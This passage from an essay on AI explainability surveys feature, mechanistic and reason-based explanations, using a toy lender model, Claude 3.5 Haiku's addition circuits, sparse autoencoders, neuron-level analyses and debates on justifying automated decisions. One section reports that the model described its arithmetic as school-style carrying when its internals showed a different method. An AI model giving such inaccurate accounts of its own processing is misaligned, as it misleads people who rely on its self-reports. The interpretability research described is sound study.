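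A *model-level* explanation covers only the neural network, not the larger system that people interact with. A language model only produces a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A chatbot adds software that picks a token, and perhaps also web search or several models working together. In the lender's system, too, the network produces a score of 70, and a separate rule turns that score into a refusal. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that this condition is a limitation, because explaining a model may not explain how a complicated system built on it behaves. They also say the field focuses on models partly for historical reasons.

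An *ontic* explanation refers to things that are really there. The surrogate from the previous section, 2.5 + 35M + 25S, reproduces all the lender's original decisions, but neither network contains a part that adds 35 points for a missed payment. The surrogate is useful for prediction, and philosophers would call it an epistemic explanation.

A *causal-mechanistic* explanation follows the process from input to output without gaps. A correlation between hot weather and ice cream sales doesn't do this, because it leaves out everything that happens in between. Stating a purpose ("the heart is for pumping blood") or appealing to a general law doesn't do it either.

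The last condition, familiar from the philosophy of science, is that an explanation be *falsifiable*, meaning that some possible observation would count against it. For example, the applicant with two missed payments falsifies the claim that Network A's hidden unit is active only when an applicant has both problems.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is *explanatorily* faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer closely match the model's own, over some specified range of inputs. A description of Network A, used to explain Network B, is behaviourally faithful on the four original cases because the outputs match. But it gets the mechanism wrong, because it gives the hidden unit's value as 0 instead of 1 for an applicant with only a missed payment,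 and as 1 instead of 0 for an applicant with both problems.

Researchers have met this stricter standard fairly well for small pieces of real networks. Kästner and Crook discuss work by Chris Olah and colleagues, who found a group of units that detect curves in the image classifier InceptionV1. The group, or *circuit*, runs through five early layers and has about 50,000 parameters. The researchers generated images that activate each unit as strongly as possible, sorted the units into families, and traced the connections back towards the input. They found that simple edge-like filters combine to detect short lines, then longer lines and rough curves, and finally curves. To check whether the units were responding only to particular curved objects, the researchers showed them artificial curves with different colours and fills, and the units still responded. One of the team then set the parameters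 of a new circuit by hand, following the same plan, and it responded to images much as the original did.

Kästner and Crook regard this last step as a severe test, one that a false hypothesis would probably have failed. That seems right only because the researchers had also derived the plan from the original circuit's connections. Networks A and B respond identically to four inputs, so similar responses alone would not have shown that the two circuits work the same way.

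### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The mechanisms of language models are much harder to work out. The best-known attempt is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), in which a team at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company released in October 2024. Among other things, the team investigated how the model adds two-digit numbers.

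A model of this type alternates between two kinds of layer. In one, units called neurons process the information at each position in the text. The other kind, called attention layers, moves information between positions. The neurons are hard to interpret because a single one often responds to several things that seem unrelated. So the team trained 30 million new units, called features, to do the neurons' job. Training kept most features inactive on any given text, which makes them easier to label. The team labelled each feature by looking at the passages that activate it.

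The resulting *replacement model* doesn't reproduce the original exactly, so for each prompt the team adds correction terms that make up the difference. They also copy the original's attention patterns without trying to explain them. They then draw a graph showing how strongly each active feature affects the others and the output, remove the unimportant parts, and group features with similar meanings by hand. Since the graph describes the replacement, it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, they suppress or activate a feature's corresponding pattern in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

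For arithmetic, the team recorded each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. On a chart of these sums, a feature that responds to one number near 36 and another near 60 appears as a blob, while a feature that depends on last digits appears as a regular grid.

For 36 + 59, the graph contains two parallel pathways. In one, features for the approximate size of the numbers feed into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds into "the sum is near 92". In the other, which handles last digits, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 feeds into "the sum ends in 5". The team compares this step to a lookup table, since the model has in effect memorised the sums of single digits. Together, the two pathways give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

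The same lookup feature, for 6 + 9, is active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one table of astronomical measurements, it is active where an observation began at minute 6 and the earlier ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number is probably 45. It is also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the volume number plus 1959 gives the year, 1995. When, in this citation, the team replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is evidence that the feature supplies the last digit of a sum, because the change would be unlikely otherwise.

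They also asked the model how it had got 95. It answered that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. The graph shows a different method. Adding 6 and 9 corresponds to the last-digit pathway, but the team found no carrying, and the model's answer omits the rough estimate. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same addition features as before, so the model had not switched to the school method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Anthropic, reports that a model can describe only a small, privileged part of its internal activity.

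The researchers report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. Even in those examples, they say they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. Nobody can interpret the correction terms, and the method can't show why attention moves information from one place to another. In another case study, where the model had to give the opposite of "small", a crucial step appeared to run through attention, so the method couldn't show it.

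The interventions have limits too. The way the team performs them guarantees that some effects on intermediate features will match the graph, so a match there isn't evidence for the graph. The team puts most weight on changes in the model's output, which the procedure doesn't guarantee. The addition study is therefore good evidence that this mechanism exists in this model, but it doesn't show that researchers could produce a similar account of any answer they chose.

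### Are these feature statements after all?

The sentence "The model estimates the sum, looks up the last digit and combines the two" describes in ordinary words which features a model uses and how. It therefore looks a lot like a feature statement, except that the features are internal.

In another of the team's cases, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. The word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the team suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

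"Texas" is the researchers' name for a pattern of numbers. The capitals example illustrates three criteria that Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt for when a pattern represents a property. The pattern has to carry information about the property. The model has to use that information, so that removing it makes the model worse at the task. The pattern must also be able to misrepresent, meaning an intervention can make the model treat an input as having the property when it doesn't. Swapping in California did roughly this, since the model then answered as if Dallas were in California.

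Meeting these criteria justifies saying that the model represents something, but a person still has to find the right word for it. This is the translation problem from the previous section, now inside the network. For example, "missed payment and short history at once" was a good label for the hidden unit in Network A while M could only be 0 or 1. With M = 2 and S = 0, the unit still computes the same function of its inputs, but it is active even though the applicant's history is long, so "problems beyond the first" is a better label.

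Some internal features may have no good label. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept *alien* if a model depends on it and people cannot understand it even with help. They conjecture that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if such concepts are rare or unimportant, and they say that they don't argue for this.

These explanations are also approximate, because the replacement model is a kind of surrogate and the team simplifies its graphs further before publishing them. So mechanistic explanations of large models are partly chains of small feature statements, each describing what one part responds to and how it affects the next. The chain includes claims about intermediate steps, which an ordinary feature statement omits, and researchers can test those claims by changing the steps one at a time. This advantage depends on having found the right parts.

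### Sparse autoencoders and their critics

For several years, most researchers thought that neurons were the wrong parts to study. Their usual explanation was *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and therefore spreads each concept over many neurons and mixes several concepts in each neuron. Their preferred remedy was the sparse autoencoder, which is closely related to the replacement units in the addition study.

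A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network trained on the activity of one layer of the model. Let h be the list of numbers that the layer produces. In the standard design, the autoencoder first computes a much longer list f, and then tries to rebuild h from it:

f = ReLU(Wh + b), and ĥ = Vf + c

Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimize both the squared difference between h and ĥ and the sum of the entries of f. The first term preserves information about h. The second pushes most entries of f to zero, so the autoencoder has to describe each input with a few active entries. Researchers then look at the texts that activate an entry and try to name it.

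Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that this procedure assumes a theory in which concepts are active only occasionally and the layer's activity is a weighted sum of them. The autoencoder will return a list of entries even if the model doesn't organise its concepts this way.

Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of forum comments, estimated how much a model's predictions worsen when the best available autoencoder reconstruction replaces a single layer's activity. The predictions usually fell to the level of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied that this seemed true but that the conversion into computing power is hard to get right. He guessed that the autoencoders could still be useful.

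A more basic worry is that the features may not reflect anything the model has learned. Sparse autoencoders can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI research has the same problem as a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis of the time, which didn't correct for the number of comparisons, found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures.

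They make the same criticism of feature attribution, which many ordinary feature statements rely on, and even of some causal analyses, so it gives no reason to prefer one level of explanation to another. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against specific alternatives. A prediction such as "this swap will turn 1995 into 1998" goes some way towards that, because a plausible label is much easier to get by accident than a correct prediction of which wrong year the swap will produce.

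### A return to single neurons

During 2026, several groups returned to analyzing neurons directly. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons give about as sparse a description of a language model's computations as sparse autoencoders do, and they built a method for tracing circuits through neurons (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*).

In October, Cammarata published a much bolder essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had worked with Olah on InceptionV1 and helped find the circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition. In that circuit, a unit for cars seemed to spread its signal over units for dogs, and the two researchers thought this stored the car signal for later units to recover. Cammarata now says that they misinterpreted what they saw and that no later unit reads that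 combination.

The essay's main figures come from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, as two "poles", and estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. The difference is due partly to better tools and newer models, and partly to a different view of what counts as one job. During training, for instance, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The neuron's history connects these examples, though they look unrelated in a list. Cammarata warns that the 90% is only a rough indication, because it depends on such judgements and on how much weak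 activity one includes.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion from the same company, tests the idea on a newer Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity at each step raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Given a short written description of a neuron, a second language model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a modest test, because the distinction is fairly easy to make. Predicting the neuron's activity token by token was harder. Replacing the real values with the predicted ones undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off. Some neurons did have several unrelated functions.

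Shone and Dunlap (2026), of Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two otherwise unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the Gospel of John. In both cases it contributes the word "John", but an automatic description of when the neuron is active didn't mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

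This figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. Cammarata counts the jobs a neuron has across all the text it processes, while Shone and Dunlap count what it contributes on a single occasion. The "John" neuron scores well on their measure, but someone who classified neurons by the topics that activate them could reasonably say it has two jobs.

The most informative reply so far concerns size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons 23 open models need for each token, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If each of those neurons in the largest model had an accurate ten-word description, the descriptions for a single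 token would come to nearly three million words. Nobody could hold that in mind, so in Zerilli's terms the account would be intelligible at best. Explaining one aspect of an answer would require fewer neurons, and Arora and colleagues attempt such explanations by tracing circuits.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) objects that findings like Goodfire's depend on which text researchers use to study a model, whereas the original hope for mechanistic interpretability was to anticipate problems in unfamiliar situations. A neuron that does one thing on ordinary web text might do another on text that nobody has tried, as the lender's hidden unit did once M could be 2.

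Clear labels do not guarantee practical usefulness. A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), found that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering a model's behaviour, neurons worked about as well as methods that need training.

### How much detail is enough

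Zerilli thinks a complete explanation is often unnecessary, and the defenders of mechanism don't deny it. Kästner and Crook accept that some methods are enough to explain particular outputs, and that people may need to know less about a system when little depends on it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the best explanation always depends on its purpose. An approximate account is enough for steering a model roughly, but guaranteeing the behaviour of a safety-critical system requires a much more precise one. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's saying that nobody interprets a neural network as such, only a network at some chosen scale of precision.

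In the lender example, different people need different information. The refused applicant wants to know whether to dispute the record of her missed payment or wait for her credit history to reach three years, and the hidden unit is irrelevant to both. The engineer who is about to let M count missed payments needs to know whether the lender runs Network A or Network B. Someone choosing a threshold needs the scores but not the parameters.

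People don't always know in advance which question they will need to ask. The lender wrote a feature statement that was complete for every applicant it had in mind, but then the records software changed. Kästner and Crook observe that ordinary people often trust a technology because they believe someone understands it deeply. If they are right, the applicant can manage with a feature statement as long as the lender's engineers do understand the algorithm deeply.

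## The case for asking for reasons

The lender's engineers could understand every parameter of Network A and still be unable to tell the refused applicant why three years of credit history is the right amount to require. The feature statement doesn't explain this either. Several philosophers and legal scholars think people often want this kind of justification when they ask why a model decided as it did, and that only a reason can provide it. They disagree about whose reason it should be and whether a model can have reasons.

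*Deep opacity and AI* (2025) traces the whole worry about black boxes to the human practice of explaining and justifying decisions. A bank manager who refuses a loan on a model's advice has to explain why, and she can say little if the model is opaque. On this view, the aim should be to enable people who use AI systems to explain their own decisions.

### Two kinds of reason

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, describe a man called John who thinks he may have caught a blood-borne disease. When a blood donation van visits his university, he gives blood for the first time, because he knows the service will test it and tell him if he is ill. He could have asked his doctor for a test, but he can't be bothered.

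John's *motivating reason* is the consideration that moved him to give blood, which was that donating would tell him whether he had the disease. A *normative reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of an act, whether or not it moved anyone. Donating would give John the information he wants, and that counts in its favour. But a test at the doctor's would give him the same information without putting patients at risk, so on balance he should have gone to the doctor. Someone who knows what moved John understands why he gave blood and can still think he was wrong to do it.

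A *reason explanation* explains an agent's action by its motivating reasons, the considerations that moved the agent to act. These differ from other causes of the action. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) quotes an example from the philosopher Maria Alvarez, in which a man punches someone who has betrayed him. The man's knowledge of the betrayal helps to explain the punch, but his reason for punching is the betrayal itself. Similarly, the fact that Network A's hidden unit had the value 1 helps to explain the applicant's score, but it would be odd to call it the network's reason for giving her a 70.

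The reason that explains a decision may not be the one that justifies it. Suppose a human loan officer refuses an applicant because he dislikes her accent. That explains the refusal but doesn't justify it, even though her missed payment and short credit history might have.

### Simple rules that make no sense

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, separate two complaints about machine learning that people often treat as one. A model is *inscrutable* if its rules are too numerous, complex and interdependent for a person to grasp. Their test is whether someone can at least partly simulate the model in her head and say what it would do with a given input. A model is *nonintuitive* if a person can see which statistical relationships it relies on but cannot think of a sensible explanation for them. As an example of a rule that is easy to follow but hard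 to make sense of, they quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who foresaw marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to people by the fruit they eat for breakfast.

A clear description of the rules resolves inscrutability, but it doesn't tell people why the rules are what they are. Selbst and Barocas point out that explanation methods and the laws that require explanations provide only the description. Yet people who hear a good description often feel that they have also learned the reasons for the rules. Selbst and Barocas think that people fill in those reasons by intuition, usually without anyone noticing.

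Selbst and Barocas give the example of a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. When people learn about the snow, they supply their own explanation, which is that wolves live in snowy places, so photographs of wolves tend to have snow in them. They would have found a similar explanation just as convincing if the huskies had been the ones in the snow. Selbst and Barocas admit that while writing, they disagreed about which animal it was and had to look it up.

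The same thing can happen with the lender's model, in which a missed payment and a short history count for more together than separately. A credit expert might explain that one missed payment means little in a long record but is most of what the lender knows about someone with a short one. If the last term of the formula were −30MS instead of +30MS, the expert could have said that new borrowers make beginners' mistakes, so a missed payment is weaker evidence about them. Both explanations are plausible, and nobody can tell which one fits the lender's borrowers without looking at how those borrowers behaved.

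Intuition works well for relationships that are obviously right or wrong. Anyone who knew about asthma could see that a model was wrong to associate it with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Selbst and Barocas ask how experts would have judged a connection with skin cancer instead, which might have been an accident of the data or a real pattern that nobody had noticed. They also discuss a study which found that employees who had installed a web browser other than their computer's default stayed longer in their jobs. The legal scholar Pauline Kim would make it illegal to rely on such a pattern if nobody can meaningfully explain it and it disadvantages a protected group.

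Selbst and Barocas object that a pattern can be strange and still legitimate, and that much of the point of machine learning is to find patterns nobody would have thought of. They don't think insisting on causes instead of correlations would help much, because the causes of human behaviour can be just as surprising.

Selbst and Barocas recommend looking at how people developed the model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. Suppose the lender's records show that its developers compared thresholds of one, two, three and five years, and chose three because defaults fell sharply after that point. The applicant then has a reason she can examine and dispute. If the records show that three years was the software's standard setting, she has a much better complaint. Selbst and Barocas say only that such records can sometimes justify a model's rules. This caution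 seems right, since careful developers can still adopt an unfair rule.

### A mortgage refused for lack of loan history

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, also thinks that people sometimes need reasons, but she doubts that automated systems can supply them. She begins by saying that people want explanations to make decisions transparent, to check whether those decisions are fair, to have some control over their own circumstances, and to know whether a system is harming society more widely.

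Different purposes call for different explanations. If an engineer asks how someone stole a car, the answer may describe the forces on the car and how the glass broke, but the thief's friend probably wants to know what made him do it. Taylor combines this with a common idea in the philosophy of science, that people can at least partly explain an event by identifying a difference maker. An explanation of an automated decision should therefore name something that made a difference, at a level of detail that suits the person asking.

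Suppose a bank refuses someone a mortgage and tells her that her lack of long-term loan history made the difference. This may be enough if she only wants to do better next time, but she might reasonably wonder why loan history matters. It may be a sign that a person borrows responsibly, or it may matter only because it correlates with affluence. Loan history is the difference maker in both cases, but Taylor considers the second basis arguably less fair and more likely to entrench existing inequality.

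She gives a similar example about YouTube. If the site recommends a conspiracy video to someone because it resembles what he has watched before, that sounds fairly harmless. It sounds worse if the site recommends it because people who watch conspiracy videos are especially likely to keep watching for hours.

Taylor concludes that some purposes require a reason explanation, because people want the justification and motivation for letting a factor make a difference, as well as the fact that it did. This creates difficulties for anyone who believes in a right to explanation. In complex systems, even the factors that made a difference may be hard to find, and it isn't enough that someone could find them in principle, because the right is meant to give actual people the explanation. People ask one another for reasons to understand each other and hold each other to account, but Taylor compares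 asking an automated system for its reasons to asking a cloud why it rained on her. Even if the required explanations existed, providing them would require banks and other institutions to be far more open than anyone has ever asked bank managers to be.

So she suggests judging automated decisions by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich or hampers social mobility, people can object to it without first discovering why. She compares this to the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than what misogynists think.

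### Whose reasons does the mortgage applicant need?

This argument depends largely on whether the mortgage case calls for a reason explanation. When the applicant asks why loan history made a difference, they could be asking for the system's reasons, the bank's reasons, or information that a more detailed feature statement would supply.

Two imaginary towns help separate these possibilities. In both, half of the borrowers have a long loan history. Five out of six borrowers with a long history are affluent, compared with only one out of six with a short history. The table shows the percentage of borrowers who repay.

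| Borrowers | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Affluent, long history | 90% | 95% |
| Affluent, short history | 70% | 95% |
| Not affluent, long history | 90% | 65% |
| Not affluent, short history | 70% | 65% |
| Everyone with a long history | 90% | 90% |
| Everyone with a short history | 70% | 70% |

In Town A, loan history is evidence of how a person borrows, whatever her wealth, while in Town B it adds no information beyond her wealth. But a model that receives only loan history would learn the same rule in both towns, because 90% of people with a long history repay and 70% of the others do. The two models could have identical parameters. Neither uses loan history "as" a sign of responsibility or "as" a sign of affluence, so there is no more detailed feature statement to give and no reason inside the system to discover. The answer to the applicant's question is a fact about borrowers,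 which the bank could find by comparing people of similar wealth in its records.

The model would sometimes contain the answer. If the model for Town B also received each applicant's savings, it could learn to ignore loan history, and a feature statement would include this. A large network might infer affluence from other inputs and represent it internally. A mechanistic explanation could then show whether loan history affected the score through that representation.

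Knowing which features a bank uses does not reveal why it chose them. A bank in Town A might use loan history because it wants affluent customers who will buy its other products, even though history is a good sign of responsible borrowing there. A bank in Town B might sincerely believe that it is measuring responsibility. To find out a bank's reasons, someone has to ask the people who chose the feature or read what they wrote at the time. Taylor accepts that a system may have reasons "by proxy" in this sense, and replies that companies usually keep them secret too. They do, but a company, unlike a cloud, has reasons, and a court or regulator can make it disclose them.

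The YouTube case seems simpler. "The system recommends similar videos, and does so more strongly when they are about conspiracies" describes an interaction between two features. Taylor calls the more detailed version a finer-grained instance of the same difference maker. People may still want to know whether the company intended this effect, but that is again a question about the company. So neither of her examples requires the system to have reasons of its own. Her doubt about difference makers in complex systems is more serious because it also applies to feature statements.

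Judging outcomes doesn't settle the mortgage case either. In both towns, if the bank refuses everyone with a short history, it turns away 83% of the people who are not affluent and 17% of those who are. Looking only at whom the bank refuses therefore shows the same disparity in each town and misses the difference in fairness that led Taylor to ask for reasons. She says it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can serve fairness and autonomy. Looking at outcomes is an obvious way to discover that something may be wrong, but an applicant deciding whether to correct her record or wait two years needs to know what the bank's system did with her own case.

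### Can a model have reasons of its own?

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, are more hopeful about getting reasons from AI systems. They begin by imagining Herbert, a human resources manager who has to fill an important post. If he rejects April, a Black woman, because of her race and gender, people can rightly blame him. But suppose a fully automated system at his company ranks April last, perhaps because of her race and gender, or because of a stand-in such as her zip code. Then it may be that nobody excluded her, so there is nobody to blame. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*.

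Baum and colleagues object to holding the system's developers responsible, because the developers may have been unable to foresee the discrimination. And if only the developers were answerable, the many companies that use the system would have little incentive to be careful.

They therefore think that a person should often make the final decision, with the system only advising. But a person is fully responsible only for what she is in a position to know she is doing. Herbert might be responsible for rejecting April without being responsible for discriminating against her. To take responsibility for following the system's advice, he needs an explanation of it, and Baum and colleagues argue that reason explanations are particularly suitable, especially when he disagrees with the advice. He and the system may each have information the other lacks, and he can't combine the two unless he knows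 what the system relied on.

This is a good argument for telling Herbert which features the system used, but it is less clear that he needs the system's reasons. Suppose a loan officer knows that the refused applicant's old bank has admitted recording the missed payment by mistake. To overrule the recommendation, she only needs to know that the score would have been 20 without the missed payment, because she can judge for herself that a bank's clerical error is no reason to refuse a loan.

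Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues against both Baum and colleagues and Zerilli. Philosophers have two main families of views about what it is to act for a reason, and Graff thinks neither fits an opaque model.

On causal or dispositional views, an agent's reasons depend on states that bring about or dispose her to the action, such as beliefs and desires. She must also treat something as counting in favour of the action, as a woman treats the rain when she takes an umbrella because it is raining. Graff finds it unclear how anything in an opaque model could ground such an attitude. The lender's network illustrates the difficulty. If a charity copied it and used the score to decide who gets free debt advice first, every number inside the network would stay the same, but a score of 70 would now help the applicant. Whether the missed payment counts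 for or against the applicant depends on what people do with the score.

On interpretative views, a reason explanation makes sense of a decision by showing it in a favourable light from the decision-maker's perspective. Whoever gives the explanation must assume that the decision-maker has recognisable beliefs and concerns, and must be able to answer further questions about why the decision-maker took one thing to count in favour of another. John, the blood donor, could say why he wanted to know whether he was ill. An explanation method can give the weight of a short credit history, but it cannot explain why a short history should count against an applicant. Graff concludes that people should think of such methods as giving other kinds of explanation, such as causal ones. Calling the results "reasons" could raise false expectations and perhaps lead users to rely on a system too much. Graff's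 dissertation, *Decision-makers without Reasons* (2026), goes further, arguing that AI systems have no moral reasons because they do not share in the human "form of life".

Zerilli can reply to the interpretative half of this argument, because he follows Dennett in treating anything as an agent if doing so helps to predict it. Dennett's favourite example is a chess computer. Someone who assumes it wants to win and knows the rules can rank its twenty or thirty possible moves and expect it to choose one of the best few. She can also answer some of Graff's further questions, for instance by saying that the computer moved its knight to threaten the queen, and threatened the queen in order to win.

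The reply works less well for the lender. Assuming that a chess computer wants to win helps with positions that nobody has seen before. The lender's model has only four possible scores, which anyone can read in a table, so it helps less to say that the model wants to avoid defaults and believes that people with both features tend to default. When the records software changed and M became a number, assuming that the model wanted to avoid defaults would not have shown whether an applicant with two missed payments would get 80 or 50.

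Zerilli could give up the word "reason". He already accepts that an explanation only has to approximate the structure of beliefs and desires. He could agree with Graff that the wolf classifier had no motivating reasons, and still hold that the explanation "it relied on the snow" is enough for people to dismiss its answer. This seems the better reply. They would then disagree mainly about whether talk of a model's "reasons" misleads users, which experiments could help to settle.

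People and machines also differ in how giving a reason affects later decisions, and *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* rejects arguments like Zerilli's from parity between the two. A loan officer who has told one applicant that short histories count against people is under some pressure to treat the next applicant the same way. Somebody else's description of a model puts no such pressure on the model.

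### Justifying decisions that nobody can explain

Babic and colleagues agree with Graff that explanation methods don't provide motivating reasons, but they think an effective explanation should. In their view, post hoc methods are supposed to do this but fail. One popular method, for example, fits a surrogate to a single applicant's result, and that surrogate may be wrong about the next applicant. They call this kind of explanation a rationalisation. A justification, unlike an explanation, needs only normative reasons, which people can supply without knowing what happened inside the model. They conclude that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it.

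Babic and colleagues argue that understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. It isn't necessary because people have trusted paracetamol for decades, relying on the trials and institutions behind it, although scientists still don't fully know how it works. To show that understanding isn't sufficient, they imagine a simple, transparent algorithm that everyone can understand but nobody who understands it would trust. It allocates donated organs by legitimate, widely accepted factors, except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car.

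They find a model for justification in the law. An appeals judge normally asks whether the trial judge made legal errors and whether the stated reasons are sound. She doesn't try to discover what actually led the trial judge to the decision, which he may not know himself.

The main example is Tom, who needs a kidney and finds that an algorithm has put him low in the queue. An account of the model's arithmetic would not tell him whether this was right. A justification would compare his need, his chances of surviving surgery and the years he could expect to gain with those of other patients. It would also stay within limits that hold whatever the consequences, such as a ban on considering his race.

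Babic and colleagues describe a queue of 100 patients to show what an unjustified result looks like. Fifty are Black, aged 20 to 30 and in good health, and fifty are White, in their fifties and in poor health. The algorithm gives the first fifty places to the White patients. Tom, who is Black, is 57th. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify this, but they consider that someone might defend the procedure as neutral, whatever its result, if coin flips had determined the order. They reply that a lottery could be acceptable for scarce vaccines in an emergency but seems the wrong way to allocate organs in ordinary circumstances. They don't decide in general whether a justification should concern the procedure, the outcomes or both, and suspect that the answer depends on the context.

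### What a justification cannot check by itself

The coin-flip defence is a factual claim that the algorithm used none of the patients' features. This is almost certainly false, because a fair lottery would put all fifty White patients first only about once in 10²⁹ attempts. In a less extreme queue, the order alone would not show that the claim was false, and someone would have to find out what the algorithm did.

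The red sports car example shows the problem even better. People distrust that algorithm because they know which features it uses. Suppose instead that it is opaque and nobody knows about the cars. Suppose fifty of the patients drive red sports cars, and the penalty reduces the number of them who receive an organ from twenty to about eighteen. Chance often produces a difference of that size, so even a reviewer who thought of sorting patients by car would probably not detect the penalty. A reviewer who examined one driver's place in the queue could probably justify it, since organs are scarce and other patients need them. Every decision might therefore look defensible even though the algorithm penalised people for their cars.

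Babic and colleagues' comparison with appeals has a similar gap, which they partly acknowledge in a footnote. Evidence that the trial judge took a bribe would matter on appeal, so what drove a decision can matter however good the stated reasons are. An algorithm's penalty for red sports cars is like the bribe, and people can't object to it if they don't know about it.

This gap is smaller for some models than for others. Babic and colleagues mention a law school that has agreed to consider only college grades and admission test scores, and uses machine learning to weight them. If the model receives nothing else, everyone knows that it can't penalise applicants for their cars, however opaque it is. It is much harder to rule out features when a model receives a patient's entire medical record, and Babic and colleagues recommend justification in place of explanation for models of that sort.

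In another of their examples, doctors treat the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak, and Black patients are four times as likely as White patients to be refused treatment. Babic and colleagues say the doctors may be able to keep this rule if the White patients really are sicker, but may have to abandon it if the measure of sickness tends to miss illness in Black patients. To find out which is true, the doctors need to know which signs of illness the measure uses and how well those signs indicate illness in each group. A feature statement identifies the signs, but the doctors need a study of the patients to learn how well they work.

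Babic and colleagues also require explanations to give motivating reasons, yet they say that machines don't generally have discernible motivations. No explanation of a model could then meet their standard, however accurate it was, so failing to meet it isn't a fault specific to post hoc methods. A feature statement only has to be true about which features affect the output and how, since it doesn't claim to report motives.

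Suppose the lender says it refuses people with both a missed payment and a short history because too many of them default. An outsider can check the claim about defaults and argue about how many is too many. Doing so may show that the rule is good, but the applicant also needs to know that the model follows it.

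## Doubts about the notion and about the need for explanation

People who argue for features, mechanisms or reasons disagree about which kind of explanation the refused applicant should get, but they mostly agree that she should get one and that it is clear enough what would count. Some critics doubt that "interpretability" has a single meaning, and others doubt that institutions usually owe people an explanation. Someone who settled the word's meaning could still think that a quick appeal would help the applicant more than an explanation.

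### One word for several properties

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton observes that researchers often call their models interpretable without arguing for it, and that their methods have no obvious property in common. Some mean transparency, which concerns how a model works. Others mean post hoc explanation, such as a sentence, a picture or a list of similar cases, which can be informative without showing how the model reached its output.

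Transparency comes in three forms. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every step to the output in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. It is *algorithmically transparent* if people understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for example, that it will converge to a unique solution.

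A model can have any two of these properties and lack the third. The lender's Network A is easy to calculate, and its hidden unit has a clear meaning, but the same training might have produced Network B instead. Linear models, which add up weighted features, have the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

| Model | Simulatable | Decomposable | Algorithmically transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's Network A | Yes | Yes | No |
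| A weighted sum of five features known only by code numbers | Yes | No | Yes |
| A weighted sum of 10,000 features with clear names | No | Yes | Yes |

Even "simulatable" may cover two properties. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, and one that is twenty questions deep can have over a million end points. Anyone could follow it for one applicant, though the whole tree would be too large to take in.

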